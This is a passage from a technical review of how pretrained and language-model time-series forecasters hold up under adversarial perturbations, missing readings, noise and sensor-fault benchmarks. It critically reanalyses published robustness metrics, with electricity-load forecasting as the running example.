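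Lengthening the context improved clean accuracy but made attacks more damaging. With ε = 0.5 and half of the readings open to attack, going from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold. The attacker could also alter four times as many readings, but that does not easily account for the increase. If a model responded linearly and every reading had the same influence, altering four times as many would move the forecast four times as far, and older readings usually have less influence than recent ones. Either the models become more sensitive when they receive more history, or the attack exploits interactions between readings that a linear estimate leaves out. Comparing $r = 1$ at 128 readings with $r = 0.25$ at 512 would help separate these causes, because the attacker can alter 128 readings in both.

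Current services use much longer contexts, and clean error also varies with length at that scale. *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026) compares models on contexts from 512 to 48,000 steps. On one dataset, Chronos-2's accuracy score stays at about 71 up to 8,000 steps, then drops to −42 at 48,000. In two other comparisons, TiRex-2's score changes by only a few points over the same range. A robustness ratio for Chronos-2 at 48,000 steps would look good because the clean forecast is so poor.

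The evidence on model size is limited. Larger models tended to degrade more under PGD, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra capacity gives an attacker more directions to exploit. Under SimBA, size made no consistent difference. Most of the families in the PGD comparison have only two sizes, and larger models often have lower clean errors, which raises their RED. TimesFM showed the opposite pattern, with the 200-million-parameter model more vulnerable than the 500-million one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's weak clean performance, which lowers its RED. The two TimesFM models are also different releases, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

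Short forecasts had a higher RED than long ones in most cases, except with Moirai. Again the likely reason is that long forecasts are less accurate to begin with, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They also gave the models 256 readings for forecasts of 480 and 720 steps, but only 128 for short ones. It is still unclear whether an attacker can move a long forecast less than a short one, and finding out would require absolute errors at a fixed context length.

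### Later attacks on TimesFM

Nobody seems to have repeated the full study, but several researchers have attacked newer versions of TimesFM. In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked the 500-million-parameter TimesFM 2.0 as it predicted 48 hourly readings of electricity consumption in northern Illinois from the previous 256. The single-step fast gradient sign method raised the mean absolute error from 0.257 to 0.534, PGD raised it to 0.665, and a black-box attack raised it to 0.425.

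PGD's RED was therefore about 1.6, against 27 for the older TimesFM on Zhang and colleagues' electricity data. The newer version may be more robust, but we can't conclude that from these numbers, because the data, the context length, the budget and the aim of the attack all differ. Ma and colleagues pulled the forecast towards zero instead of pushing it away from its clean value, and this limits the damage. Their published errors imply data with a variance of about 0.8, so if zero is close to the mean, a forecast of zero throughout would have a mean squared error of about 0.8. PGD raised the error from 0.182 to 0.673, most of the way to that limit. An attack that pushes the forecast away from its clean value has no such limit, which is how TimesFM's errors could grow so large in the earlier study.

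Ma and colleagues were testing a detector and made sure the attacks succeeded before they tried to detect them. Their figures are good evidence that TimesFM 2.0 is vulnerable, but a less reliable estimate of the damage a typical attack would do.

Two master's projects at San José State University attacked TimesFM 2.5 on electricity data. Achar (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models via Causal Tracing*, divided a context of 1,024 readings into four segments and attacked the one with the largest gradients. A small edit to the model's weights then reduced the mean squared error under PGD by a factor of 96 to 860 across four customers' series. Nagabhushan (2026), in *Causal Tracing and Parameter Editing on Time-Series Foundation Model*, reports a 26-fold reduction from a similar edit. Both projects show that PGD works on TimesFM 2.5. But their reductions cannot be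 converted to a RED, because they compare the attacked model's error before and after the edit. Achar's edit aims to recover the clean forecast, so a factor of 860 could reflect a very damaging attack or a modest one that the edit almost fully corrected.

### Language models as forecasters

Some forecasters use language models trained on text. LLMTime writes a time series as a string of digits and has a model such as GPT-4 continue it. Time-LLM keeps the language model frozen and trains additional layers that convert the series into a form the model can process.

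Liu and colleagues attacked both, along with TimeGPT, which Nixtla trained on time series. They could only query the models, which predicted 48 readings from the previous 96. They limited changes to the input to 2% of the dataset's mean, and used two conventional networks, iTransformer and TimesNet, for comparison. The figures below are the percentage increases in the published mean absolute errors, averaged over the five datasets.

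| Forecaster | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-3.5 | 6% | 26% |
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 11% | 30% |
| LLMTime with LLaMa 2 | 6% | 12% |
| LLMTime with Mistral | 8% | 13% |
| Time-LLM with GPT-2 | 7% | 33% |
| TimeGPT | 3% | 25% |
| iTransformer | 6% | 10% |
| TimesNet | 1% | 4% |

The averages combine very different results across datasets. The attack raised TimeGPT's error by 51% on exchange rates but by only 1% on Istanbul traffic. Part of this difference may come from setting the budget at 2% of the mean. Exchange rates usually vary little around their mean, so a change of that size can be large compared with the movements the model has to predict. Even random noise of the same size raised TimeGPT's error on exchange rates by 12%.

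Liu and colleagues conclude that language-model forecasters are generally less robust than the conventional networks. The results in the table support this for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Time-LLM, but LLaMa 2 and Mistral were only slightly worse than iTransformer. The conventional networks were trained on each dataset's full training set and Time-LLM on 10% of it, so Time-LLM was not strictly frozen before the attack. LLMTime and TimeGPT made zero-shot forecasts.

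The attack itself is weaker than its name, directional gradient approximation, suggests. It adds a small random signal $\theta$ to the context, measures the change in the forecast's distance from a target of random noise $\mathcal{Y}$, and divides by $\theta$:

$$g_i = \frac{\mathcal{L}\bigl(\mathcal{Y} - f(x+\theta)\bigr) - \mathcal{L}\bigl(\mathcal{Y} - f(x)\bigr)}{\theta_i}.$$

It then changes each reading by ε in the direction of the sign of $g_i$. The numerator is the same for every reading, so the signs of $g$ either all match the signs of $\theta$ or are all opposite to them. The search therefore only chooses between a random pattern and its opposite. As printed, the update picks the one that leads away from the target, which is presumably a mistake. Choosing between two random patterns should work barely better than random noise, so the code behind the results may use more probes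 than the formula does.

In a few cases noise did more harm than the attack. LLMTime with Mistral, for example, had an error of 0.066 under noise and 0.062 under attack on weather data. A language model that samples its forecasts can also produce different forecasts from the same context, and the probe is so small that this variation could determine the sign. The results are best read as a lower limit on how vulnerable these forecasters are.

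Ma and colleagues used the same attack with a larger budget on three energy datasets. TimeGPT's error rose by 28%, 59% and 175%, TimesFM 2.0's by 32%, 65% and 91%, and Time-LLM's by 43%, 16% and 33%. On two of the three datasets, error rose more for TimeGPT and TimesFM, which were trained on numbers, than for Time-LLM, which is built on a language model. The 2024 results might have suggested the opposite.

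Altering every reading is unrealistic in many settings, so *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting* limits the attack to a certain number of time steps and searches for the most effective ones. When Ma and colleagues altered 40% of the readings given to TimesFM 2.0, the error reached 0.403, compared with 0.425 for the full attack. Because they had set up the sparse attack to have a similar effect to the full one, the small difference doesn't show that the other 60% of readings hardly matter.

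### Transfer from one model to another

In the abstract of their December 2025 revision, Zhang and colleagues report that attacks transfer weakly between the six models, but they give no figure. They take this as a sign that each model fails in its own way. If the same false readings fooled every model, an intruder could prepare them on any public one.

Adversarial perturbations can also transfer weakly between models that aren't pretrained. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* tested small networks trained on the same dataset, which should favour transfer. It computed perturbations on one network, SegRNN, and applied them to three others, using electricity transformer data. PGD, a multi-step attack, raised the three networks' mean squared error by only 4.1% on average, compared with 5.7% for the single-step method. A longer search can fit the perturbation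 so closely to one model that it loses its effect on others, so weak transfer may be due as much to the attack as to the models. The paper's own method, which adds momentum to the search, transferred best in almost all of its comparisons.

How much weak transfer protects a defender depends on how similar the attacker's model is to the target. It doesn't protect a utility that runs a model with public weights, since the attacker can download the same model. A privately fine-tuned TimesFM probably resembles the public version much more than TimesFM resembles Moirai, and there appear to be no published transfer results for models that similar. Weak transfer also doesn't stop an attacker who can query the target directly, as the SimBA results show.

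### Current models without a published test

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published adversarial test of TimesFM-3, Chronos-2, Moirai 2.0, TiRex, TiRex-2, TabPFN-TS-3 or the t0 models. The only tests of TimesFM 2.5 appear to be the two master's projects. The language models in Liu and colleagues' study are several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the attacks on current ones.

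The older scores are a poor guide to most of these models because the designs of Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM have changed so much since the tests. The tests included no predecessor of TiRex.

Of the models these studies don't cover, Chronos-2 would be the easiest to test, because an ordinary gradient search should work on it. A test should include attacks that change a series' forecast by perturbing the other series in its group, which none of these studies includes.

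## Testing with random noise and missing values

To test for accidental damage, an evaluator can draw perturbations at random instead of searching for the worst one. Each altered context requires one forecast, and the average over many draws estimates the harm from measurement errors and lost readings. Researchers have run such tests on Chronos-2, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex, which appear to have no published adversarial results.

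### Giving every model the same bad data

The evaluator should generate the gaps once, from a fixed seed (the number that determines a random generator's output), and use them for every model. Otherwise, one model might lose the readings from an evening peak and another those from a quiet night, and their errors could differ only because of the gaps. Because models accept contexts of different lengths, it is safest to place the gaps in the full history before cutting out each model's context. Fixing the seed makes the test repeatable, but measuring how much the result depends on the random draw requires several seeds.

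Tests should vary the share of missing readings separately from their arrangement. Comparing 10% scattered gaps with a 50% block cannot show whether the share or the arrangement mattered. It also helps to nest the gaps, so that every reading missing at 10% is also missing at 25%. Similarly, noise can be increased by scaling up one random pattern.

The evaluator then computes each model's robustness ratio relative to its clean error. A faulty set-up would raise the clean error and make the model look more robust than it is, so the evaluator should first check that the clean run reproduces the model's published score. Before their missing-data test, Meyer and colleagues matched Chronos-2's published scores exactly, and TiRex's to within 2% on 9 of 12 tasks.

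### Erratic forecasts without any perturbation

Some forecasts go wrong even on clean data. In *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025) forecast requests to Huawei's cloud functions in five-minute steps, using the previous 520 readings. Moirai's forecast was reasonable at one time step, chaotic at the next, and reasonable again one step later. Neighbouring contexts share 519 of their 520 readings, and none of the readings had been perturbed. An evaluator who had added noise at the middle step without a clean run would have blamed the noise. It also helps to forecast from neighbouring start times, to see how much the error varies on clean data.

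A forecast that copied the last day beat all six pretrained models on all four datasets at all three horizons. On one dataset, 96 steps ahead, its mean absolute scaled error was 1.40, against 3.64 for Moirai, 4.34 for Chronos and 5.06 for TimesFM. A robustness ratio close to 1 would not be a reason to use models whose forecasts are this poor.

The test put the models at a disadvantage, though. The 520 readings cover about 43 hours, so the models had to recognise a daily cycle from fewer than two repetitions, while the baseline had the length of the cycle built in. The models were also early versions, some of them the smallest in their family. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports better results on network traffic. Ten steps ahead, TimesFM and Chronos-2 had a symmetric percentage error of 17%, compared with 22% for ARIMA.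 TimesFM's error fell from 36% with 180 readings of context to 21% with 1,260.

Newer models still fail on some clean series whose continuation is obvious. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, another pretrained forecaster, on 28 types of artificial series and found that all three underestimated exponential growth. They also supplied a covariate that revealed the target's future values, because it was a copy of the target running ahead of it. For a random walk, this lowered Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of a forecast that repeats the last value.

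A model that ignores a covariate will pass any test that adds noise to that covariate, so the evaluator should first check that removing it makes forecasts from clean inputs worse. On German electricity prices, Meyer and colleagues found that forecasts of load, solar and wind output cut t0-alpha's loss by 51%, so errors in those inputs could make its forecasts much worse.

### What missing readings cost

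Meyer and colleagues tested the effect of missing data on 12 forecasting tasks from GIFT-Eval, each from a different dataset, with time steps from 15 minutes to a month. They deleted between 10% and 75% of the readings in each context, either scattered or in contiguous blocks to simulate sensor outages. Both patterns removed the same number of readings at a given rate. The table shows the robustness ratio in CRPS, as a geometric mean over the 12 tasks.

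| Pattern | Model | 10% missing | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | t0-alpha | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.56 |
| Scattered | Chronos-2 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Scattered | TiRex | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Blocks | t0-alpha | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.42 |
| Blocks | Chronos-2 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Blocks | TiRex | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.36 |

Scattered gaps increase error more than blocks do for every model at every rate, which surprised Meyer and colleagues. They attribute this to scattered gaps reaching every patch, while blocks leave most patches complete. If each reading has a 10% chance of going missing, only $0.9^{32}$, or about 3%, of t0-alpha's 32-reading patches stay complete, whereas a single block of the same total length leaves almost 90% of them complete. The first 10% of scattered gaps should therefore do disproportionate harm. This matches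 the results, in which they raise t0-alpha's error by 12% and the next 15 percentage points add only another 6. About 19% of Chronos-2's 16-reading patches stay complete at the 10% rate, which may be one reason its error rises less there.

The position of the gaps may matter too. Scattered gaps usually remove some of the most recent readings, whereas a randomly placed block often leaves them intact. Random placement seldom produces an outage that is still under way when the utility makes its forecast, or one that coincides with a grid emergency. The evaluator should separately test a block of missing values at the end of the context.

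One dataset, daily COVID-19 deaths, strongly influences the averages. With 75% scattered gaps, the error on it rose by a factor of 6.5 for t0-alpha, 5.7 for TiRex and 4.4 for Chronos-2. Without this dataset, the three models' averages at that rate would fall to about 1.37, 1.33 and 1.13. Error on high-frequency operational series barely rose.

Meyer and colleagues attribute the large increase to the short history, which has too few values left after 75% are removed (about 45 of 182 daily values). But the number of values can't be the whole explanation, because t0-alpha's forecasts for this dataset were 22% better from the last 64 values than from all 182. Those 64 values are recent and consecutive, whereas 75% scattered gaps remove the latest three days on average. In an epidemic, the latest days are probably the most useful for forecasting.

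Chronos-2 lost the least in every case except blocks at 10%, where the three models were nearly level. Part of its lead comes from forecasting the series of each dataset jointly, because a value missing from one series could still be present in a related one. If 75% of the readings go missing independently in ten related series, at least one series has a reading at about 94% of the time steps. A failed network link would cut off readings from all the meters behind it at once, and grouping those meters would not help. Tests of Chronos-2 on grouped series should therefore include shared gaps as well as independent ones.

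### Marking gaps and filling them

In these tests the models could treat the gaps as unobserved, and t0-alpha masks them as Chronos-2 does. Other pipelines fill the gaps before the data reach the model. Toner and colleagues replaced missing values with zeros and then summed the data into five-minute totals, so a lost value made a total too low without leaving a visible gap. Zero may be right for a function that received no requests but rarely is for electricity consumption. A more elaborate option is to fill the gaps with a pretrained model such as TabPFN-TS, which *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?* (2025) tests under four patterns of missing data.

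Filling in missing values can create a pattern that the true data doesn't have. Suppose a load repeats the values 40, 50, 60 and 50 every four hours, and the meter's connection fails during every other peak. The table shows the first eight hours of a 16-hour history, and the last eight hours are identical. The forecast continues whatever pattern the history contains.

| Treatment of the gaps | Hours 1 to 8 | Mean | Forecast for hours 17 to 20 | MAE |
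|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaps | 40 50 60 50 40 50 60 50 | 50 | 40 50 60 50 | 0 |
| Marked as missing | 40 – – – 40 50 60 50 | 48 | 40 50 60 50 | 0 |
| Filled with a straight line | 40 40 40 40 40 50 60 50 | 45 | 40 40 40 40 | 10 |
| Filled with zeros | 40 0 0 0 40 50 60 50 | 30 | 40 0 0 0 | 40 |

Here, filling the gaps with a straight line turns the four-hour cycle into an eight-hour one, and a model that continues this cycle correctly will miss the next peak. If the gaps are marked as missing instead, the remaining readings still fit the true cycle, although a real model might not find it. A model's score on data with marked gaps therefore doesn't show how well it will forecast when a pipeline fills them. Filled gaps are also harder to notice, because every value is plausible.

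### Noise and spikes in current models

The largest recent noise test is in *EIDOS* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a pretrained forecaster of the same name. The model learns to predict both future values and its own internal representation of the future. Zhou and colleagues compared it with Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 on all 97 GIFT-Eval tasks, using contexts of 2,048 readings and one fixed seed. One test added Gaussian noise of 0.2 to 0.8 times the context's standard deviation. The other added spikes of eight standard deviations, up or down at random, to between 5% and 20% of the readings. The table gives the normalised CRPS at the lowest and highest levels, with the ratio to the clean score in brackets.

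| Model | Clean | Noise, 0.2 | Noise, 0.8 | Spikes, 5% | Spikes, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.481 | 0.523 (1.09) | 0.725 (1.51) | 0.538 (1.12) | 0.986 (2.05) |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.515 | 0.581 (1.13) | 0.797 (1.55) | 0.636 (1.23) | 1.074 (2.08) |
| EIDOS | 0.547 | 0.581 (1.06) | 0.720 (1.32) | 0.603 (1.10) | 0.925 (1.69) |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that their training method makes forecasts markedly more stable. The ratios support this conclusion, but Chronos-2 would still mostly be the better choice for users. It had the lowest error for noise up to 0.6 standard deviations and for spikes in up to 10% of readings. Chronos-2 and EIDOS were level when 15% of readings had spikes, and EIDOS had lower error than Chronos-2 only at the highest level of each test.

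Those highest levels are far from normal operation. Spikes in a fifth of the readings raise the context's standard deviation to about 3.7 times its clean value, nearly as much as the false reading of 500 kilowatt-hours did in the household example. The utility's measurement error of 0.6 megawatts is only 0.02 of its load's standard deviation, a tenth of the smallest noise level tested. If noise ten times as large worsens Chronos-2's forecasts by about 9%, ordinary measurement error should be a minor concern for the utility.

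### Language models and small linear models

Language models used as forecasters seem to be more sensitive. In *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) added three kinds of noise to eight series from the Monash archive, a public collection of forecasting data. Gaussian noise adds random errors, constant noise adds a fixed deviation, and what they call missing noise replaces the true value with a constant, often zero. They compared language models with DLinear-S and RLinear-S, two small linear models trained only on the input sequence given to the language model. The last three columns show the change in mean absolute error.

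| Forecaster | Clean MAE | Gaussian | Constant | "Missing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.825 | +12% | +9% | +20% |
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | +5% | +13% | +31% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.888 | 0% | +6% | +7% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.720 | +8% | +22% | +17% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.721 | +43% | +25% | +39% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 0.701 | +27% | +17% | +21% |
| DLinear-S | 0.707 | 0% | +1% | +1% |
| RLinear-S | 0.718 | 0% | 0% | +4% |

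GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B were slightly more accurate than both linear models on clean data, but less accurate than both under every kind of noise. Unlike the frozen language models, the linear models are trained on the noisy context, so the noise can change their weights. They are probably less affected by the noise because training fits one set of weights to many overlapping windows, so individual errors partly cancel.

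The percentages are rough because they come from only eight series. Park and colleagues don't state the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, so the result can't be compared with the EIDOS test. The "missing" column measures the effect of false readings, not gaps. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, show that a language model can take a gap as non-numerical text, with no filling. Park and colleagues don't test that option.

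GPT-4 continued some artificial curves, scaled between 0 and 1, almost perfectly, but adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised its error significantly. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is the conversion of numbers into text tokens, which can make a tiny numerical change look large. Going from 0.499 to 0.500, for example, changes every digit after the decimal point. Longer inputs helped the language models only slightly but helped DLinear-S a great deal. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) found that similar amounts of noise lowered several language models' errors on real transformer data, so the effect of tiny noise may depend on how clean the series was to begin with.

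## Testing with sensor faults and changes of regime

TS-Fault, the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues released in June 2026, generates structured faults from explicit settings, including each fault's start, duration and size. A fault operator alters the context but not the actual future, so to score well a model has to predict the true continuation from a partly false history.

A fault in an uninformative stretch of the context would hardly affect the forecast. The generator therefore scores candidate windows $W$ and places the fault in one of the highest-scoring:

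$$S(W) = \lambda_1 S_{\mathrm{cp}} + \lambda_2 S_{\mathrm{per}} + \lambda_3 S_{\mathrm{var}} + \lambda_4 S_{\mathrm{pred}}.$$

The change-point score $S_{\mathrm{cp}}$ is high where a simple predictor fitted to one half of the window fails on the other half. $S_{\mathrm{per}}$ is higher at the peaks and valleys of the main cycle, and $S_{\mathrm{var}}$ is higher in volatile stretches. For $S_{\mathrm{pred}}$, the generator hides the window from a reference model and measures how much that model's forecast changes. The weights $\lambda$ differ between types of fault. The reference model may rely on different readings from the model under test, so the chosen window may affect some models less than others.

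### Four types of fault

A time-warped shock is a short event that appears at the wrong time. For example, a substation's meter spikes during an overload, but a buffer delivers the readings two hours late. The generator adds a spike, a decaying burst or a brief offset, then shifts, stretches or unevenly distorts that part of the time axis.

A dependency fracture breaks the usual link between series, though each still looks plausible by itself. The generator picks the most closely correlated series and adds a common event to all of them, but gives the event the wrong delay, size or direction in some. For example, if a cold front normally raises load at one substation and then at a second an hour later, the second substation's load might instead fall, or rise five hours late.

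Regime-transition missingness combines a lasting change with lost data. A grid might enter emergency operation, with lower demand and a flatter daily cycle, while its monitoring system loses blocks of readings around the change. The generator splits the series into a trend $T$, a seasonal cycle $S$ and a residual $R$. From a switch time $\tau$, it gradually replaces the original values with

$$\bar{z}_t = T_t + \Delta_\beta (t - \tau) + \Delta_b + a_s S_{\varphi(t)} + c_r R_t.$$

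Here $\Delta_b$ changes the level, $\Delta_\beta$ adds a slope, $a_s$ rescales the cycle, $\varphi(t)$ changes its timing, and $c_r$ rescales the residual. Gaps are most likely to begin midway through the switch, and the generator fills them before the model receives the context.

In a cascading failure, one faulty sensor affects other parts of the system. For example, a stuck temperature sensor on a transformer might mislead a controller, which then moves load to neighbouring transformers. To simulate such failures, the generator makes the upstream sensor drift, saturate, round coarsely or stick. It passes the error on to dependent series with a delay and a fading weight, and deletes more of their readings where that error is larger.

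Zhao and colleagues call regime changes and cascades mechanism-level faults because they change the process that generates the data as well as the recorded values. The test still scores forecasts against the original, unperturbed future. This is appropriate for a sensor fault, which affects only the record, but not for a grid emergency, because a model that correctly infers the new regime from its context gets a large error.

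### What happened to the 21 models

Zhao and colleagues used four datasets of readings from electricity transformers, one of electricity load with 321 series, and one of weather. Each model received 336 readings and predicted the next 96. They fitted 18 models to the datasets or to each context, and ran TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai frozen. The paper cites the original publications for these three, so the results probably describe early versions. The design includes five severity levels, for a total of 120 settings with 20 paired windows each.

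The table shows ten of the models. LSTM and GRU are recurrent networks, TCN is a convolutional network, DLinear is a small linear model and iTransformer is a transformer trained on each dataset. The two middle columns give median increases in mean squared error. The last column gives estimates derived from the published errors.

| Forecaster | Clean MSE | MSE under faults | Increase, regime change | Increase, cascade | Estimated forecast shift |
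|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 9% | 8% | 0.2 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 | 26% | 23% | 0.3 |
| TCN | 0.874 | 7.389 | 900% | 57% | 2.6 |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.59 | 15,300% | 465% | 4.6 |
| DLinear | 0.562 | 66.85 | 25,400% | 1,800% | 8.1 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.16 | 38,000% | 3,400% | 9.1 |
| Last value repeated | 1.238 | 129.5 | 27,400% | 2,100% | 11.3 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 45,800% | 4,900% | 12.3 |
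| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 87,200% | 10,200% | 12.7 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 69,000% | 5,800% | 12.8 |

The estimated shift is the square root of the increase in error, assuming that the shift is unrelated to the model's errors on clean inputs. Judging by those errors, the data appear to be standardised, so the unit is probably one standard deviation.

Time-warped shocks and dependency fractures had little effect on error. None of the 21 models had a median increase above 18% for shocks or 3% for fractures. Zhao and colleagues counted 884 cases in which error rose at least tenfold, 537 from regime changes and 347 from cascades. Each of these two fault types was tested on 625 combinations of model, dataset and severity, so error rose at least tenfold in 86% of regime-change cases and 56% of cascade cases.

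The small increase in error from dependency fractures is weak evidence of robustness. The original Chronos and TimesFM forecast each series separately, so a false link between series cannot affect them. Newer models can combine series but may make little use of the links. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues added water levels from a Delaware River gauge about 14 hours upstream of the target, Chronos-2's error fell by 5.9% and DLinear's by 24.2%. Averaging across series could also hide large increases in error on a few of them. If 321 series had similar errors on clean data, a fracture that doubled the error on five of them would raise the average by only 1.6%.

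### Do accurate models break more easily?

Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.544 (p = 0.011) between clean accuracy and robustness. iTransformer, for example, ranks third for clean accuracy and last for robustness. They conclude that choosing models by clean error favours fragile ones.

That correlation depends on measuring robustness by relative degradation, which penalises models with a low clean error. If we instead rank the 21 models by the absolute increase in their published mean squared error, the correlation with clean accuracy is about 0.04. Zhao and colleagues' separate correlations for regime changes and cascades, 0.03 and 0.06, are also close to zero. Clean accuracy therefore barely predicts how well a model will withstand these faults, and the results don't show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

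Another weakness of the published robustness ranks is that they use each model's median degradation. The median stops a few extreme settings from dominating, but half of the settings are shocks and fractures, which do little harm, and the other half are regime changes and cascades, which usually do a lot. The median therefore falls near the boundary between the two halves and depends mostly on borderline settings. This explains how repeating the last value can rank fourth for robustness although its error rose about a hundredfold. TCN ranks first, even though its error under faults was more than nine times LSTM's.

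Relative scores also affect comparisons between datasets. Zhao and colleagues say that high dimensionality makes faults more severe, and point to TimesFM's robustness ratio of 2,090 on the dataset with 321 series. Its ratio was only 334 on a transformer dataset with seven series, but its error under faults was slightly higher there, at 234 compared with 214. The ratio was lower because TimesFM's clean error on the smaller dataset was about seven times as high.

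### Is pretraining the cause?

The three pretrained models had the highest errors under faults, both absolute and relative. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models rely on learned patterns of periodicity, smoothness and co-movement between series. A frozen model cannot adapt when a fault breaks those patterns, so relying on them increases the error, although it helps on clean data.

Learned expectations can't explain most of the error, because a forecast that repeats the last value has none, and its error rose from 1.238 to 129.5. ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which are also not pretrained, reached 121.7 and 126.7. By the estimates in the table, the pretrained models' forecasts moved only 9 to 13% farther than the last-value forecast. Learned expectations might explain this extra movement, for instance if the models extended a false trend into the future.

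A simpler explanation is that the faults moved the most recent readings very far. The last-value forecast changes only when the final reading does, so its error measures how far the generator moved that reading. Shocks and fractures had a median effect of zero on this forecast. If regime changes and cascades account for all of the increase, they moved the final reading by about 16 standard deviations, with about 5 at the mildest level and 24 at the most severe. These are root-mean-square values, so a few extreme cases may raise them considerably.

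The utility in the earlier example has an average load of 200 megawatts. The mildest faults would change its last load reading by about 140 megawatts, and the most severe by about 710. A basic range check would catch many of these readings before they reached the model.

The ability to follow such a shift is partly built into pretrained forecasters, because they normalise each context and add back to the forecast any constant that was added to the whole context. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, confirmed this on the released Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5. Doubling a real context exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecast, and adding 1,000 to both the context and the future changed its error by 0.78%, which they attribute to rounding. TimesFM's largest relative deviation was below 0.0000002.

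TS-Fault's regime changes affect only part of the context, so this property does not determine the exact size of the movement. It does show that these models do not learn a fixed normal level for a series, as a network trained on one dataset with fixed normalisation constants can. Some of the apparent effect of pretraining may therefore come from normalising each context separately.

An evaluator could separate the two by training the same LSTM once with fixed constants and once with per-context normalisation, then running both versions through TS-Fault. Bishi and colleagues made a similar change to Graph WaveNet, a traffic-forecasting network trained only on weekday data. With per-context normalisation, the rise in its error from weekdays to weekends shrank from 43% to 26%, but its average weekend error increased from 24.67 to 27.85 vehicles per 15 minutes. So normalisation alone can make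 a model look more robust on a relative score while its forecasts get worse.

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026), which uses milder faults, gives some support to the view that pretrained models are fragile. It limits drift to 0.75 standard deviations, noise to 1 and single spikes to 7.5. It excludes cascades and changes to the underlying process, so the original future remains an appropriate target. Of the architectures compared, Chronos-2 degraded most under its worst fault on ETTh1, an electricity-transformer dataset, and on a set of road-traffic series. It was the only pretrained model tested, and it received just 96 hourly readings. Its fragility may come from the short context or from its own design, and linking it to pretraining would require testing more pretrained models.

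### Why the LSTM barely reacted

The LSTM's error rose only from 0.733 to 0.780. Zhao and colleagues think the hidden state of a recurrent network smooths out the fault. Another possibility is that the network cannot produce a forecast far outside its usual range.

An LSTM carries information forward in hidden values $h_j$, each of which stays between −1 and 1. If the final layer computes the forecast as $c + \sum_j w_j h_j$, then

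$$|\hat{x} - c| \le \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The forecast cannot move beyond this limit, however extreme the input. GRU, which had the second-smallest increase in error, has the same kind of limit.

The results across severity levels fit a limit on LSTM's response to shifts better than they fit smoothing. From the mildest level to the most severe, the last-value forecast's error rose from 12.2 to 283.6. If LSTM were smoothing, passing on a fixed fraction of each shift, its added error should also have grown about 26-fold, but its total error rose only from 0.77 to 0.79.

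Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) measured such a ceiling in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*. They trained an LSTM to predict river flow in 196 Swiss catchments and then gave it extreme rainfall. The LSTM could not predict a flow above 73 millimetres per day, although its training data included a flood of 183. Its gates also kept some of the information about the extreme rainfall out of its memory. The task differs from TS-Fault's, but the result shows how the property that protects an LSTM from false readings can also make it underestimate a real flood.

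LSTM does use its input, since its error is 0.733 and a forecast that always gave the mean of standardised data would have an error of about 1. But no fault can change that constant forecast, so it would probably have the third-lowest error under faults in TS-Fault, behind GRU and LSTM. A low error under faults therefore doesn't show that a model can recognise a fault.

### False shifts and real ones

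A forecaster should ignore an apparent shift caused by a sensor fault but follow a real change in the system. The same problem arises in filtering, which estimates the current state of a system from imperfect measurements. *Optimally Robust Kalman Filtering at Work* (Ruckdeschel, 2010) distinguishes outliers that affect only the measurement from those that change the system. A filter should dampen the effect of measurement outliers and follow system changes as fast as possible, but it cannot distinguish the two immediately after a suspicious reading.

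Ruckdeschel's solution is to run a cautious filter and a responsive one side by side. The combined filter normally outputs the cautious estimate. After several surprising readings in a row, it switches to the responsive estimate and corrects the most recent values. A window of five readings worked well in the examples. This rule suits isolated false readings, but a stuck meter can also produce many surprising readings in a row, so the combined filter would eventually follow the stuck value.

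Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead (2020), in *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter*, point out that the right belief about the true state after an outlier often has two peaks, one close to the earlier value in case the reading was false and one far from it in case the change was real. A change in trend can be even harder to detect because it may take many readings to show.

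Suppose the utility's total drops from 200 to 180 megawatts. Either one substation's data went missing, in which case the true load is still 200, or a factory closed and the load really is 180. Let $p$ be the probability that a drop of size $b$ is real, and let $m$ be how far the forecast moves in response. If the forecast is otherwise perfect, its expected squared error is

$$p(b-m)^2 + (1-p)m^2.$$

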